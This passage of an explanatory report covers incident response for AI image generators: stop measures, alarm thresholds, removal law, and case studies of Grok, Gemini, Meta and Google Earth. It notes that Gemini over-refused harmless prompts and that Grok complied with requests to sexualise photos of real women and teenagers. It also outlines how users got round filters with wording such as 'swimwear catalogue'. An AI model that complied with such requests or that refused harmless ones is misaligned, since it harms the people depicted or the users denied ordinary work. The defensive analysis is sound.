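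Leaving everyone anonymous wouldn't protect the reviewer either. The press focused on the safety driver in Arizona without a register, and an employer can always find out who was on shift. A register can protect junior staff by showing that someone more senior chose the threshold, the staffing and the time per picture, but only if the company includes those decisions. That is a good reason to fill it in from the top of the organisation down.

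The best answer to the objection is to assign duty, authority and resources together. Before the review manager accepts responsibility for severe cases, she should see a list of what she will control, how many reviewer hours she will have and whom she can call at night. She should be free to decline if the authority or resources are inadequate. If she accepts and circumstances change, she needs a way to pass responsibility to someone more senior.

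In the earlier example, a new feature doubled complaints and added 200 hours of work a week. The review manager can ask in writing for those hours, or for permission to block all images with uncertain scores. If the operations manager refuses both, he becomes answerable for the backlog, and the register should record this. The review manager remains answerable for how well her team uses the hours it has. Without such a rule, a company can give someone an impossible job and then blame her for failing.

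Naming people as answerable may also make them too cautious. A policy lead who expects to lose her job over one intimate image, but hears nothing when the filter blocks a thousand harmless pictures, will block too much. It helps to make someone else answerable for wrongful blocking, and to judge the policy lead on whether her decision was reasonable given what she knew. Chaturvedi and colleagues call liability without accountability "punishment without proof". Such punishment is less likely if investigators ask what information, authority and resources she had at the time.

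No study has yet shown that developers who name an owner for each decision produce fewer harmful images than those who don't. The more modest case for a register of owners is that it identifies someone who can find out why a harmful image got through and has the power to prevent the next one. A contractor paid by the hour to press "allow" or "block" can do neither, so she shouldn't be listed as an owner.

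## How should a generator be stopped when it misbehaves?

A duty incident manager who can switch a feature off without asking permission still has to decide how much to switch off. If a user has found a way to turn a colleague's photograph into a nude image, closing his account may be enough, but not if he has posted the method on a forum. The manager needs a range of measures, from closing one account to switching off the whole feature, and engineers have to build them before anything goes wrong.

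### From one picture to the whole product

The times below are estimates for a hosted generator whose engineers have prepared each measure in advance.

| What stops | Mechanism | Speed | Side effects | Who may trigger it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One output | A filter refuses the request, halts generation or withholds the file | Seconds | A user may lose a harmless picture | The filter, or a reviewer if the company holds the picture |
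| A session | The system ends the conversation | Seconds | The user loses work in progress | An automatic rule |
| An account | The company suspends or closes it | Minutes after the decision | An innocent user loses access to everything else in the account | An automatic rule for a short suspension, a reviewer for closure |
| A type of request | Staff change a policy, blocklist or threshold | Hours, or weeks if a classifier needs retraining | Similar harmless requests fail | Policy lead, or the duty incident manager in an emergency |
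| A feature | The servers stop offering it | Minutes | Every honest user of the feature loses it | Duty incident manager |
| A region | The servers refuse all requests from one country | Minutes | Honest users there lose the product, while others disguise their location | Duty incident manager, with a lawyer's advice |
| A model version | Engineers restore the previous one | Minutes to hours | Old faults return | Duty incident manager and the engineer on call |
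| The product | All generation stops | Minutes | Every app built on the generator stops working too | Duty incident manager, who then calls the chief executive |

Software has to handle the narrowest measures, because a person would be too slow. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which checks images and Sora 2 videos step by step and blocks unsafe ones in real time. OpenAI's cut-off for unauthorised voices ends the session instead. Ending a session is nearly as quick, but the user can usually open another straight away.

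If the account belongs to another company, the developer should block only the man's identifier, so that the app's other users keep their access.

Blocking a generator in one region suits a legal problem in one country better than a safety problem, because a man outside the region could still use the generator to turn a photograph of a woman who lives inside it into a fake nude.

When the cause is unclear, the incident manager should start with a broad measure and narrow it as she learns more. Turning off photo editing for an hour annoys people but can be undone, while the company can't retrieve a picture that somebody has saved. For the same reason, restarting should need a more senior person's approval than stopping. The company shouldn't punish her for a reasonable false alarm, or she will hesitate next time.

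### ChatGPT's 24-hour suspension

In November 2026, OpenAI introduced a 24-hour account suspension for people who try to obtain child sexual abuse material through ChatGPT. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT suspenderá por 24 horas a quien busque material de abuso sexual* (2026), ChatGPT also shows a warning and ends the conversation. The warning explains that sexualising children causes harm even when the material is artificial, and offers specialist help to stop. Repeated attempts can lead to a longer suspension, permanent closure of the account or a report to the authorities.

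A pause like this interrupts someone who would otherwise spend the evening rewording his request. It could also give reviewers a day to examine his account before he returns.

Suspensions may not all last 24 hours. Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests*, which draws on OpenAI's Help Centre, reports that OpenAI suspends accounts only in some cases and has set no standard period. The user gets an email with the reason and the length, and can appeal, but an appeal doesn't automatically restore access.

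The measure covers personal accounts on the web and in the mobile apps. It doesn't yet cover business, education or healthcare workspaces, voice mode or the desktop apps, though OpenAI's ordinary refusals don't depend on it. People who use ChatGPT without signing in may see the warning, but they have no account to suspend. Infobae reports that Joel Scanlan of the University of Tasmania independently evaluated a trial of the deterrent messages, but it gives no results. The pause may lead some people to stop and others to switch to a different generator.

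For other violations, OpenAI can warn a user, block a response or prevent the user from sharing the chat, and it reserves bans for egregious behaviour. Preventing sharing is useful for a doubtful picture because it limits the audience without cutting the user off from other work.

### Switches, rollback and safer modes

A feature switch is a setting that the company's servers check before handling each request. When the incident manager turns it off, the servers refuse the next request, and nobody has to install new software. A switch inside the phone app would be much weaker, because the feature would keep working for everyone who hadn't updated.

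The switch has to cover every route to the model. Turning off photo editing on the website achieves little if the same edits still work through the API. Pictures already in the queue will still be generated unless the switch cancels them. Engineers also have to decide what a server should do when it can't read the switch's setting. It should probably refuse to edit photographs of people in that case.

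Rolling back to the previous version works best when the problem began with an update. If users have instead found a new way to misuse the generator, the previous version may have the same weakness. An engineer can check by running the prompts that caused the problem through both versions, provided the company has kept the old one ready to run.

A company that rolls back a generator should restore the old model together with the filters, thresholds and policy it was tested with. If OpenAI restored filters built for still pictures but kept Images 2.6, for example, it might have no check on the movement in the model's GIFs. Rollback can also undo repairs, so someone needs a list of the faults that will return.

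Switching to a safer mode keeps part of the product working. A photo editor might still change backgrounds but refuse to alter a person's body or clothes. It could also hold every edit of a person for review, although the reviewing time adds up quickly. If the smaller developer's users made 100,000 such edits a week, reviewing them at ten seconds each would take about 278 hours, nearly half the hours its 20 reviewers have.

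Testers should try to get around the safer mode's restrictions before the company needs it. If an editor blocks requests to change a person's clothes but accepts "show her at the beach", users will soon find that they can get the same result with the second request.

### Changing the written policy

How fast a company can block a new type of request depends on its filters. To change what a conventional classifier blocks, people have to collect and label new examples, then retrain and test it. OpenAI's Safety Reasoner takes the written policy as input each time it classifies an item, so OpenAI only has to edit the policy.

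Suppose users learn that asking for a "swimwear catalogue" gets round the rule against undressing people. The policy lead could add a sentence: "If the upload shows a real person, treat a request to replace their clothes with swimwear or underwear as a violation." The model could apply it to the next request. OpenAI says this is faster than retraining a classifier. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that it takes hours instead of weeks.

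OpenAI also uses this flexibility when it releases a model, often starting with stricter policies and adjusting them as it learns about the risks in real use. The checks take a lot of computing power, and in some launches before October 2025 safety reasoning used as much as 16% of the total.

Other companies can download gpt-oss-safeguard, which works in a similar way. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* describes it as a text classifier, so the maker of an image generator could use it to check prompts but would need something else for photographs. OpenAI has also published policies for it, including a set announced in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). One company could presumably warn another about a new trick by sending it a paragraph to add to its policy.

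A quick policy edit can still introduce mistakes. Maginative reports that the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored only 46.3% on OpenAI's own test, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5. The test was strict because the model had to apply several policies correctly to each item. If there were five policies and mistakes on each were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would score about 47%. Even so, the new sentence about swimwear could easily block a shop that wants to edit pictures of its own models. The policy lead should first test the sentence on a saved set of harmless and violating requests, and keep the old wording in case she needs to restore it.

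Safety Reasoner also takes time to read a policy. OpenAI sometimes lets the user carry on while the check is running, and intervenes if it finds a problem. That may be fine for a long written answer, but a user could save a picture before the check finished, so the check has to finish before the picture is shown.

### When should the alarm sound?

Suppose a large developer's reviewers confirm an average of two severe cases an hour, each one an intimate image of a real person that reached a user. Even two is too many, but the hourly count varies by chance, and the company needs to be able to tell that variation from a real change.

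If the cases are independent and their average rate is steady, the hourly count follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of λ, the chance of at least *k* cases in an hour is

P(N ≥ k) = 1 − Σ e^(−λ) λ^i ÷ i!, summed from i = 0 to k − 1.

For λ = 2 and k = 7, this probability is about 0.45%. A week has 168 hours, so a threshold of seven cases would give about 0.76 false alarms a week. The table compares this threshold with two higher ones and shows the average wait for an alarm if the true rate rose to five or eight cases an hour.

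| Alarm at | False alarms a week | Average wait at 5 an hour | Average wait at 8 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 cases | 0.76 | 4.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 8 cases | 0.18 | 7.5 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 10 cases | 0.008 | 31 hours | 3.5 hours |

Waiting for an eighth case would spare the company about 30 false alarms a year. If the rate jumped to eight an hour, the delay would be about 20 minutes and there would be three more victims. But at five an hour, the delay would be more than three hours and there would be about 16 more victims. The higher threshold does the most harm when the fault is modest, because a serious fault quickly produces eight cases.

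Seven seems the better threshold for calling the incident manager, because a false alarm would only wake her and take perhaps half an hour of her time. The company could set the servers to switch the feature off automatically at ten, a threshold that would be reached by chance only about once every two and a half years.

If the average is three pictures an hour by day and one at night, a threshold of seven gives about 2.8 false alarms a week, compared with 0.76 at a steady two an hour. The company should therefore set separate thresholds for busy and quiet hours. One man making seven pictures in ten minutes would also set off the alarm, when it would be better to stop his account than the whole generator. Counting accounts instead of pictures avoids this.

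How soon the alarm sounds also depends on how quickly reviewers confirm cases. If severe cases wait six hours in the queue, the alarm will sound at least six hours late. A second alarm could count pictures that a classifier has flagged but nobody has checked. It would be faster but less reliable.

### A procedure for an image-editing feature

Most published guidance on AI incidents covers security or AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, rather than image generators. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) follows the stages in a 2012 NIST guide to computer security: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and work after the incident. *AIR* (2026) builds similar stages into an agent's operation, so that software handles much of the response. The order suits a media generator too, although this guidance doesn't show how well it would work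 there.

A company that lets users edit photographs of people might adopt the following procedure. The time limits are invented.

1. The procedure starts when the alarm sounds, when reviewers confirm that CSAM has reached a user, or when the police or a hotline report a serious case. Any reviewer can also start it if she sees the same new trick on three accounts.
2. The duty incident manager answers within ten minutes, or the call goes to the next person on the rota. She records every decision and its time. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, recommends such a log.
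3. Within 30 minutes she contains the problem. If she recognises the trick, she blocks that type of request. Otherwise she turns off all edits to photographs of people and cancels the queue. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists other options for the developer of a model, such as revoking API access or returning to a version known to be safe.
4. Before anyone repairs the fault, an engineer saves the prompts, uploads, outputs and account histories, and notes which model, filters, thresholds and policy were in use. Only a few authorised staff can open possible CSAM.
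5. Reviewers search for every picture made with the same trick since the fault began, including those that nobody has reported. They remove hosted copies and shared links, and add the files' fingerprints to a blocklist.
6. The company answers everyone who complained, warns the owners of apps that use the feature, and reports any CSAM to NCMEC. A lawyer checks which regulators it has to tell. If a child is in immediate danger, the reviewer calls the emergency services without waiting for any of this.
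7. Engineers run the saved prompts through the current and previous versions to find the cause. They also have to explain why the release tests missed it.
8. The head of safety decides whether to restart the feature. She needs a cause that engineers can reproduce, a repair that stops every saved prompt, 3,000 new attempts without a violating picture, and enough reviewers for the complaints still waiting.
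9. Every three months, the company rehearses the whole procedure.

Step 4 can conflict with ordinary good practice, because staff will want to delete the pictures at once and an engineer may overwrite the faulty settings while trying to help. According to Business Today, ChatGPT's new suspension hides the flagged chat from the user's history, which isn't the same as erasing it from OpenAI's records. The company needs its copy to handle an appeal, help the police and test the repair, but it should set a date for deleting whatever it no longer needs.

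The hardest people to notify are those who don't know that a picture exists. The company may have only a photograph of a woman's face. It could run the photograph through a face-recognition service, but it would be searching for a stranger without her consent and might contact the wrong person. If the user's requests include her name and workplace, the company could reach her more reliably. Someone trained to support victims should contact her, because a blunt automatic email could be very distressing and might look like a scam.

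The company should restore the feature to a small share of users first and adjust the alarm to match. If 5% of users get the feature back, the normal rate of two severe cases an hour falls to 0.1, so an alarm set at seven an hour would almost never sound. The company could instead count cases over 48 hours. It would expect about five if the repair worked, and 12 if the rate were still equivalent to five an hour across all users. A threshold of ten would give a false alarm about 2.5% of the time and detect the fault about 76% of the time. A lower threshold would also be reasonable, since few users would notice another delay.

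After the incident, staff should permanently add the saved prompts to the tests, as *SoK* recommends. *SoK* also suggests tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imaginary incident, to shorten the time to contain a real one. Talking won't show whether the switch works, so someone should occasionally turn the feature off for five minutes at a quiet hour and try every route to it, including other companies' apps. At least one rehearsal should start at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, with no warning to the person on call.

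### Legal deadlines for removal

The law may require a company to remove a picture long before it understands what caused the problem. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act gives the platforms it covers 48 hours to remove an intimate image shared without the depicted person's consent, whether it is a photograph or AI-generated. National Law Review's *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) explains that the 48 hours begin when the platform receives a valid written request. The request must include the person's signature and contact details, enough information to find the picture, and a short statement of her good-faith belief that it is nonconsensual. The platform must also make reasonable efforts to remove known copies within the same 48 hours.

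The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has enforced these duties since 19 May 2026, and a violation can cost up to $53,088. It first sent warning letters to several unnamed platforms, according to National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026). In September, the FTC published instructions for reporting platforms that fail to act within 48 hours, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). It is unclear whether the agency has fined anyone yet.

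Some generators may fall outside the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The definition in Mondaq's *May 19 Deadline For TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* covers services that primarily provide "a forum for user-generated content", and those that routinely publish or host intimate images without consent. As with the European Union's Digital Services Act, a public video feed fits the definition more easily than a private generator. Coverage also depends on the picture. An ordinary swimsuit photo probably wouldn't count as intimate under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, so the picture of the colleague in underwear might not either.

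A developer can still treat her complaint as if the Act applied. National Law Review's *What Platforms Need to Know About Compliance* (2026) reports an FTC attorney's advice that companies should accept requests from people without an account, number each request and tell the person the outcome. They should also consider using hashing to stop the same picture from reappearing. This advice would suit a generator just as well.

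India's deadlines are much shorter. Since 20 February 2026, platforms have had two hours from a complaint to remove intimate images and deepfakes, down from 24, according to Financial Express' *Just two hours*. They have three hours, down from 36, to obey a court or government order to remove other unlawful content. A government statement in August, reported in IANS' *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (2026), gave the same limits. The Federal's *India mandates 3-hour takedown for AI content* says the two-hour limit includes partial nudity, and that the rules cover providers of AI tools such as ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini. A company that misses the deadlines could lose its safe harbour, which protects it from liability for what users post.

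In the earlier example, the company contained the colleague's picture eight hours after she complained. If both laws applied, it would have met the American deadline of 48 hours but missed the Indian deadline of two hours.

Two hours is very little time to establish who is in a picture and whether she agreed to it. In Outlook India's *AI, Anonymity and Accountability*, Prateek Waghre of the Tech Global Institute calls the standard unrealistic and suggests that platforms may rely more on automated systems. A company could hide the picture when it receives a plausible complaint and have a reviewer decide later whether to restore it. Some people will abuse this to hide pictures they merely dislike. That seems acceptable for intimate images but much less so for political satire, because the complainant may only want the picture hidden for two hours.

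### Weights that people have downloaded

None of the stopping measures works on a copy of the model that the developer doesn't run. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep them. The developer can take the file off its own site, ask other sites to do the same, and publish a safer version. But the old copies will still work, and people who want to make fake nudes from photographs have every reason to keep them. Companies that offer the model to their own users can still turn it off, so the developer should at least warn them.

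The decision to release therefore matters more for an open model, and pre-release tests have to cover uses the developer never intended. OpenAI did some of this testing with gpt-oss-safeguard, which is meant to classify text but which people could also use as a chatbot. OpenAI added no biological or cybersecurity data in training, so it relied on the worst-case estimates it had already made for the underlying models.

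For an open image generator, testers should remove the filters and retrain a copy on explicit pictures of adults, as some users certainly will. The developer could also offer the model only as a hosted service for the first six months and see how people use it. If that use would force the developer to switch off a feature, it shouldn't publish weights that include the feature.

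## What happened when companies had to intervene?

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, runs on the company's own servers, so xAI could have switched off Grok's image editing at any time. But in January 2026 the company took about two weeks to announce a block on requests to undress people in photographs, and users could still make such pictures in some of the ways they had before.

### Undressing requests on X

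xAI also owns the social network X, where Grok has a public account. Anyone could reply to a stranger's photograph, mention the account and ask for a change, and Grok would post the altered picture in the same conversation. Users had been asking it to undress women since at least May 2025. The requests snowballed in late December, when, according to Fortune (2026), Grok apparently began granting large numbers of requests to modify pictures that other people had posted.

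On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from that day to 8 January, about 14 times the 311,762 it posted in the nine days before.

Users got past Grok's safeguards with plain requests. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the European non-profit AI Forensics, describes teenagers who posted photographs of themselves with harmless requests, such as to appear as a ballerina. Other users then asked Grok to put the teenagers in a tiny bikini or a sexual pose, and it complied. A tester could probably have found the problem in an afternoon by trying ten obvious prompts on a photograph of a consenting adult.

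On 6 January, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that a four-day surge had brought the highest engagement in X's history. He did not mention the images. A company can mistake a sudden rise in use for success if it doesn't also track what people are making.

People outside the company raised the alarm publicly. Users complained, journalists and researchers collected examples, and French ministers reported Grok to prosecutors on 2 January. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain what it was doing to protect people in the UK. On 6 January, Fortune found that Grok would still put a woman in a "transparent bikini" on request.

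### Estimating the number of images

Nobody outside the company has a full count of the sexualised pictures. The three main estimates come from AI Forensics, the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit that researches online hate.

| | AI Forensics | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 25 December to 1 January | 1 to 7 January | 29 December to 8 January |
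| Images examined | 20,000 | 525,000 | 20,000 |
| What counted | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children |
| Share of images | 53% | At least 41% | About 65% |
| Estimated total | None | 1.8 million of 4.4 million | 3 million of about 4.6 million |

All three analyses used software to sort the images. Bouchaud used a Google model to identify whether each image showed a person, how old the person looked and what they were wearing, then checked 100 images by hand. Conger and colleagues at the New York Times used one model to find women and another to identify sexual images, and reviewed a selection manually. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* described CCDH's analysis as "AI-assisted", while a CCDH spokesperson described the sample as manually reviewed.

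CCDH classed 12,995 of its 20,000 sampled images as sexualised and scaled that up to an estimate of 3 million. With a sample that large, chance would shift the total by only about 30,000 either way. The definition of "sexualised" matters far more. CCDH counted anyone in swimwear or underwear, which would include a fictional character or a woman who asked to see herself in a swimsuit. It might not count a real woman whom a stranger had put in an SS uniform, though she would have at least as much reason to object.

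The estimate for children is less certain because it rests on a small count. CCDH found 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which scales up to about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a 95% range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and any mistakes in judging age would add to the uncertainty. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 CSAM images. This claim is stronger than the evidence allows, because 23,000 is the middle of a range and some of the images may not meet a legal definition of CSAM.

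Bouchaud's count was lower. The Google model classified about 400 of the 20,000 images (2%) as showing someone who looked 18 or younger, and a manual check of those found 30 young women and girls in minimal attire. The sample mostly predated the surge, and the check would have missed any child the model had classified as an adult. Some press reports gave the 2% figure without explaining that most of those images showed young people in ordinary clothes.

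Musk had also sued CCDH in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January. The New York Times used its own data and a narrower definition and reached a total of the same order of magnitude, so the evidence for the scale of the problem doesn't depend on CCDH alone.

### The limit to paying users

X's first measure was to stop Grok's account from making images for people who didn't pay. Conger and colleagues date this to 8 January, while AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) gives 9 January. Both dates are more than a week after the surge began. According to the AI Forensics timeline, Grok's account had already apologised on 28 December for sexualised images of two young girls, which was the first apparent admission of a problem.

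The limit reduced the number of pictures considerably, but it didn't make any type of picture unavailable. AI Forensics found that verified users, who pay for their status, made 22% of the images before the change and nearly all of them afterwards. If those users had kept asking at the same rate, more than one picture in five would still have appeared. Free users could also still use X's own "Edit image" button and the separate Grok website and app.

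The limit to paying users had some merit as an emergency measure. A company can identify and ban a paying user more easily, and fewer requests mean fewer victims. But the limit didn't protect people from being undressed by users who paid. AI Forensics complained that X had made money from the restriction instead of removing the capability. If the engineers couldn't yet separate undressing from other edits, they could have stopped all edits to photographs of people as a first step while they worked on the problem.

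### The wider block

On 14 January, X announced that it would stop Grok from editing "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". Euronews (2026) reported that the block applied to everyone, including paying users.

AI Forensics looked at Grok's public images again on 13 and 14 January and found people in minimal attire in fewer than 10% of them, down from about half at the end of December. The group took this as a sign that X had added safeguards. Much of the drop must have come before the block was announced, so less publicized filter changes and the limit on free users may have contributed. The figure doesn't isolate the effect of the block.

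Conger and colleagues reported on 22 January that, after the block, Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still dressed women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. A rule that bans a particular garment usually leaves similar ones allowed. A rule against changing a real person's clothes without their agreement would have covered the leotards, but it would also have blocked many harmless costume pictures.

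The bigger gap was outside X, in Grok's standalone service. On 19 January, AI Forensics analysed 2,000 users' conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, some of it involving people it suspected were minors. AI Forensics doesn't explain how it chose the conversations, so they can't show what share of all Grok's output was sexual, but they show that the standalone service could still make such pictures five days after X's announcement.

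Ofcom gives a more favourable account. It says that after it contacted xAI in January, the company also restricted the standalone service so that people couldn't generate or view images of real people in revealing clothing. Both accounts could be true if the restriction came a little later or worked badly. *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026) reports that Reuters found Grok still making sexualised images of people, even when users said the people hadn't consented. In June, journalists were still finding sexualised deepfakes of famous women that Grok hosted.

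Blocking new pictures also didn't remove the old ones. South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample, or about 29 of the 101, were still on X on 15 January. Grok's own account had posted all of them, so the company could have found them without waiting for complaints. It could have hidden every image the account had posted since late December and restored the harmless ones as reviewers cleared them.

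The company added later controls in stages. By 19 March, only paying users could use the image tool on Grok's website and app. By October, the company had also stopped people with UK internet addresses from viewing, generating or sharing pornographic content made with the standalone image tool, and had barred its companion chatbots, such as Ani, from sexually explicit conversations with UK users. These UK restrictions were meant to protect children from pornography. They may also help a woman whose picture someone in Britain wants to alter, but users in other countries can still try to alter it.

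### Conditions for a restart

xAI never fully stopped Grok's image generation, so it had no restart to announce. Some governments did stop it. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the weekend of 10 and 11 January, and the Philippines followed on 16 January.

The Philippines restored access on 21 January, after xAI committed to removing certain tools because of concerns about child safety. Malaysia followed on 23 January, after X had announced additional safeguards, and Indonesia on 1 February. The blocks gave the company a reason to promise changes, but its promises are weaker evidence of change than tests of the service. Only days before the Philippines restored access, AI Forensics had found the standalone service producing explicit pictures.

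### Public answers and safety staff

Much of the early public response came from the chatbot's account. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes a post from Grok containing an admission of "lapses in safeguards" and a promise of an urgent fix. A chatbot can generate an apology whenever someone asks for one, so readers could not tell whether an employee had approved the promise.

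On 3 January, Musk warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. His warning covered users' responsibility but not the company's, although Grok had made and published the pictures. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, reported that the statement from X's safety team focused on child abuse material, and that Musk published or reshared at least 30 posts celebrating Grok on 7 and 8 January.

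On 14 January, Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors generated by Grok, "literally zero". CCDH's 101 images don't directly contradict him, since its definition included swimwear and underwear. But a company could truthfully report no naked images of children while its product generated images of real children in bikinis. X and xAI didn't respond to a New York Times request for comment.

The size of xAI's safety team may be one reason for the slow response. Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that the Grok team in charge of preventing major harms had two or three people for most of 2025. She qualifies the number with "supposedly", and it doesn't necessarily include X's moderators or anyone xAI brought in when the scandal broke.

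Reviewing all 4.4 million pictures at ten seconds each would have occupied about 320 people for those nine days. But two or three people could have noticed the problem and switched the feature off, if they had the authority. It is unclear whether they had it, and that matters more than how many people there were.

### The investigations into X

Ofcom opened its investigation on 12 January, a week after it first contacted X. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) lists the duties in question, which include preventing people from seeing intimate images and CSAM, taking illegal content down quickly, and reassessing risk before a significant change to the service.

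In October, nine months later, Ofcom announced that it had gathered its evidence and would now decide whether X had complied. It had examined how X assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report it, and how X decided on those reports. If Ofcom has reasonable grounds to believe X broke the law, it will issue a provisional view, and X can respond before the final decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. X's separate commitments on reviewing hate and terror posts don't resolve the investigation.

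During the inquiry, Ofcom also discovered that some account holders could see pornography on X without proving they were adults, and X changed its service in response. Ofcom then narrowed the rest of the investigation to illegal content, complaints and reporting. It can't investigate how people made illegal images in the standalone Grok service, because of gaps in how the law covers chatbots. Ofcom says it is still discussing the wider application of the Act with xAI (since renamed SpaceXAI).

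The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) says the Commission will examine whether X properly assessed the risks of adding Grok, and whether X sent the Commission a special risk report before doing so. heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X* reports that the Commission saw no need for immediate measures because X had repeatedly tried to adjust its filters.

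That investigation was still undecided in early December 2026, when Vergnolle criticised X's risk reports. None of X's three annual reports assessed Grok, the generative AI product on its own network, as a potential risk. One rated the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item" because X considered its controls adequate. AI Forensics had noted in January that X's reports recognised generative AI in general as a significant risk.

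Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it. She wants the Commission to say clearly that platforms can't leave out built-in services. Her argument seems persuasive for the account that replies to users on X, but less so for the separate website. AI Forensics wrote in January that the Digital Services Act didn't cover Grok's own website and apps, which gives the company an incentive to move risky features there. The EU's ban on systems that make intimate images without consent, in force since 2 December, applies to the generator itself and may narrow this gap.

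Other authorities have investigated separately. In February, PBS reported on an Irish inquiry into Grok under European privacy law. The same month, Paris prosecutors searched X's offices in an investigation that began with other allegations, including abuse of algorithms, and later widened to include sexual deepfakes. In June, Canada's Privacy Commissioner found that Grok's image generation had violated Canadian privacy law. Investigations like these take months, so an incident manager can't rely on them for guidance on the first evening.

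### Google's pause of Gemini

Two years earlier, Google had chosen a much broader first measure. Its Gemini chatbot gained the ability to generate images of people in early February 2024. Users soon posted historically inaccurate results, including Black and Asian people in German uniforms from the Second World War. On 22 February, Google paused the generation of all images of people. Gemini could still draw landscapes, animals and objects.

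The next day, Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president at Google, publicly explained what had gone wrong. Google had tuned the model to show a range of people, but hadn't allowed for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become too cautious and was refusing harmless prompts. Both problems came from attempts to make the product safer or fairer, which is a reason to test whether safeguards cause harm as well as prevent it.

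Raghavan promised extensive testing before Google turned the feature back on, but he didn't say what standard it had to meet. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, hoped to restore it within weeks, but it took about six months. In late August 2024, Google began restoring images of people with a newer model, Imagen 3, first for paying users in English. The new version didn't support photorealistic pictures of identifiable people or any pictures of minors.

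Google's pause kept users from making many harmless pictures, including ordinary portraits, for half a year, but it spared engineers from guessing which historical request would go wrong next. xAI had a stronger reason to stop everything first, because Grok's pictures sexualised real women and children, while Google's mostly embarrassed the company and offended viewers.

### Two faster withdrawals

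On 10 July 2026, Meta removed an option in its image generator, Muse Image, that let people use public Instagram accounts. It had introduced the option only days earlier. The underlying problem was consent, because someone who makes her account public has agreed to let strangers see her photographs, but not to appear in pictures they generate.

Meta's measure was simple because the option was a separate part of the product. Engineers could remove it without training a filter to recognise which pictures people would object to, and users could keep the rest of the generator. But if a generator accepts uploads, a user can still save a photograph from a public account and upload it. That takes more effort and gives the company an upload to check, but the person in the photograph still hasn't agreed.

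Google acted even faster with its AI satellite images in Google Earth, withdrawing them on 31 July, a day after launch. Satellite images can cause harm even when they show no people. People use Google Earth to see what is there, so a convincing but wrong picture of a bridge or a military base could mislead them in a way that the same picture in an art app wouldn't. A label within the product stops helping once the picture is shared elsewhere without it.

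A day is also too short for much harm to build up or for many users to come to depend on a feature, which probably makes it easier to approve withdrawing it. By the time xAI acted, Grok's image editing was bringing X record traffic, and switching it off would clearly have put that traffic at risk.

### Comparing the cases

The table covers the first measure in each case. "Not established" means that the dates of launch and withdrawal don't settle the point.

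| Case | Who detected the problem | Time to first action | First measure | Was it broad enough? | Restart criteria published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, 2026 | Users, journalists and researchers | More than a week after the surge | Limit Grok's images on X to paying users | No, paying users and other routes could still produce the pictures | None |
| Gemini, 2024 | Users | About three weeks after launch | Pause all images of people | Yes | A promise of extensive testing, without a pass mark |
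| Muse Image, 2026 | Not established | Days after launch | Remove the Instagram option | Yes for that option, but not necessarily for uploads | None known |
| Google Earth, 2026 | Not established | One day after launch | Withdraw the AI satellite images | Yes, inside the product | None known |

Removing a whole feature or option ends the problem sooner than restricting its users or filtering its output, provided the company is willing to lose the harmless uses for a while. Google and Meta took this approach, and engineers can define exactly what to remove. xAI first restricted who could use the feature and then tried to separate acceptable pictures of women from unacceptable ones, while the other ways of reaching the generator stayed open.

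Speed is harder to compare. More time passed between Gemini's launch and its pause than between the surge and Grok's first limit, but the two intervals start at different kinds of events. A fairer comparison would start when somebody at each company first knew of the problem, and that date could be found only in the companies' internal logs. The table also doesn't show how many people each fault harmed before the company acted.

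No company published a measurable condition for restarting in any of the four cases. Google came closest when it promised testing in the Gemini case. Without a condition, outsiders can't tell whether a feature came back because engineers had fixed it or because press coverage had faded. Publishing one needn't help attackers, because a company could announce how many attempts its testers will make and how many failures it will accept without revealing the prompts.

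Four cases are too few to show that broad measures generally work better, and they are also a biased sample. Problems that staff catch internally rarely become known, so public cases nearly always make companies look worse at detecting problems than they are. Suppose a company has 100 serious faults in a year, and its staff find and repair 90 before anyone outside notices. If journalists find the other ten, someone who studied only the public cases would conclude that the company never detects its own faults.

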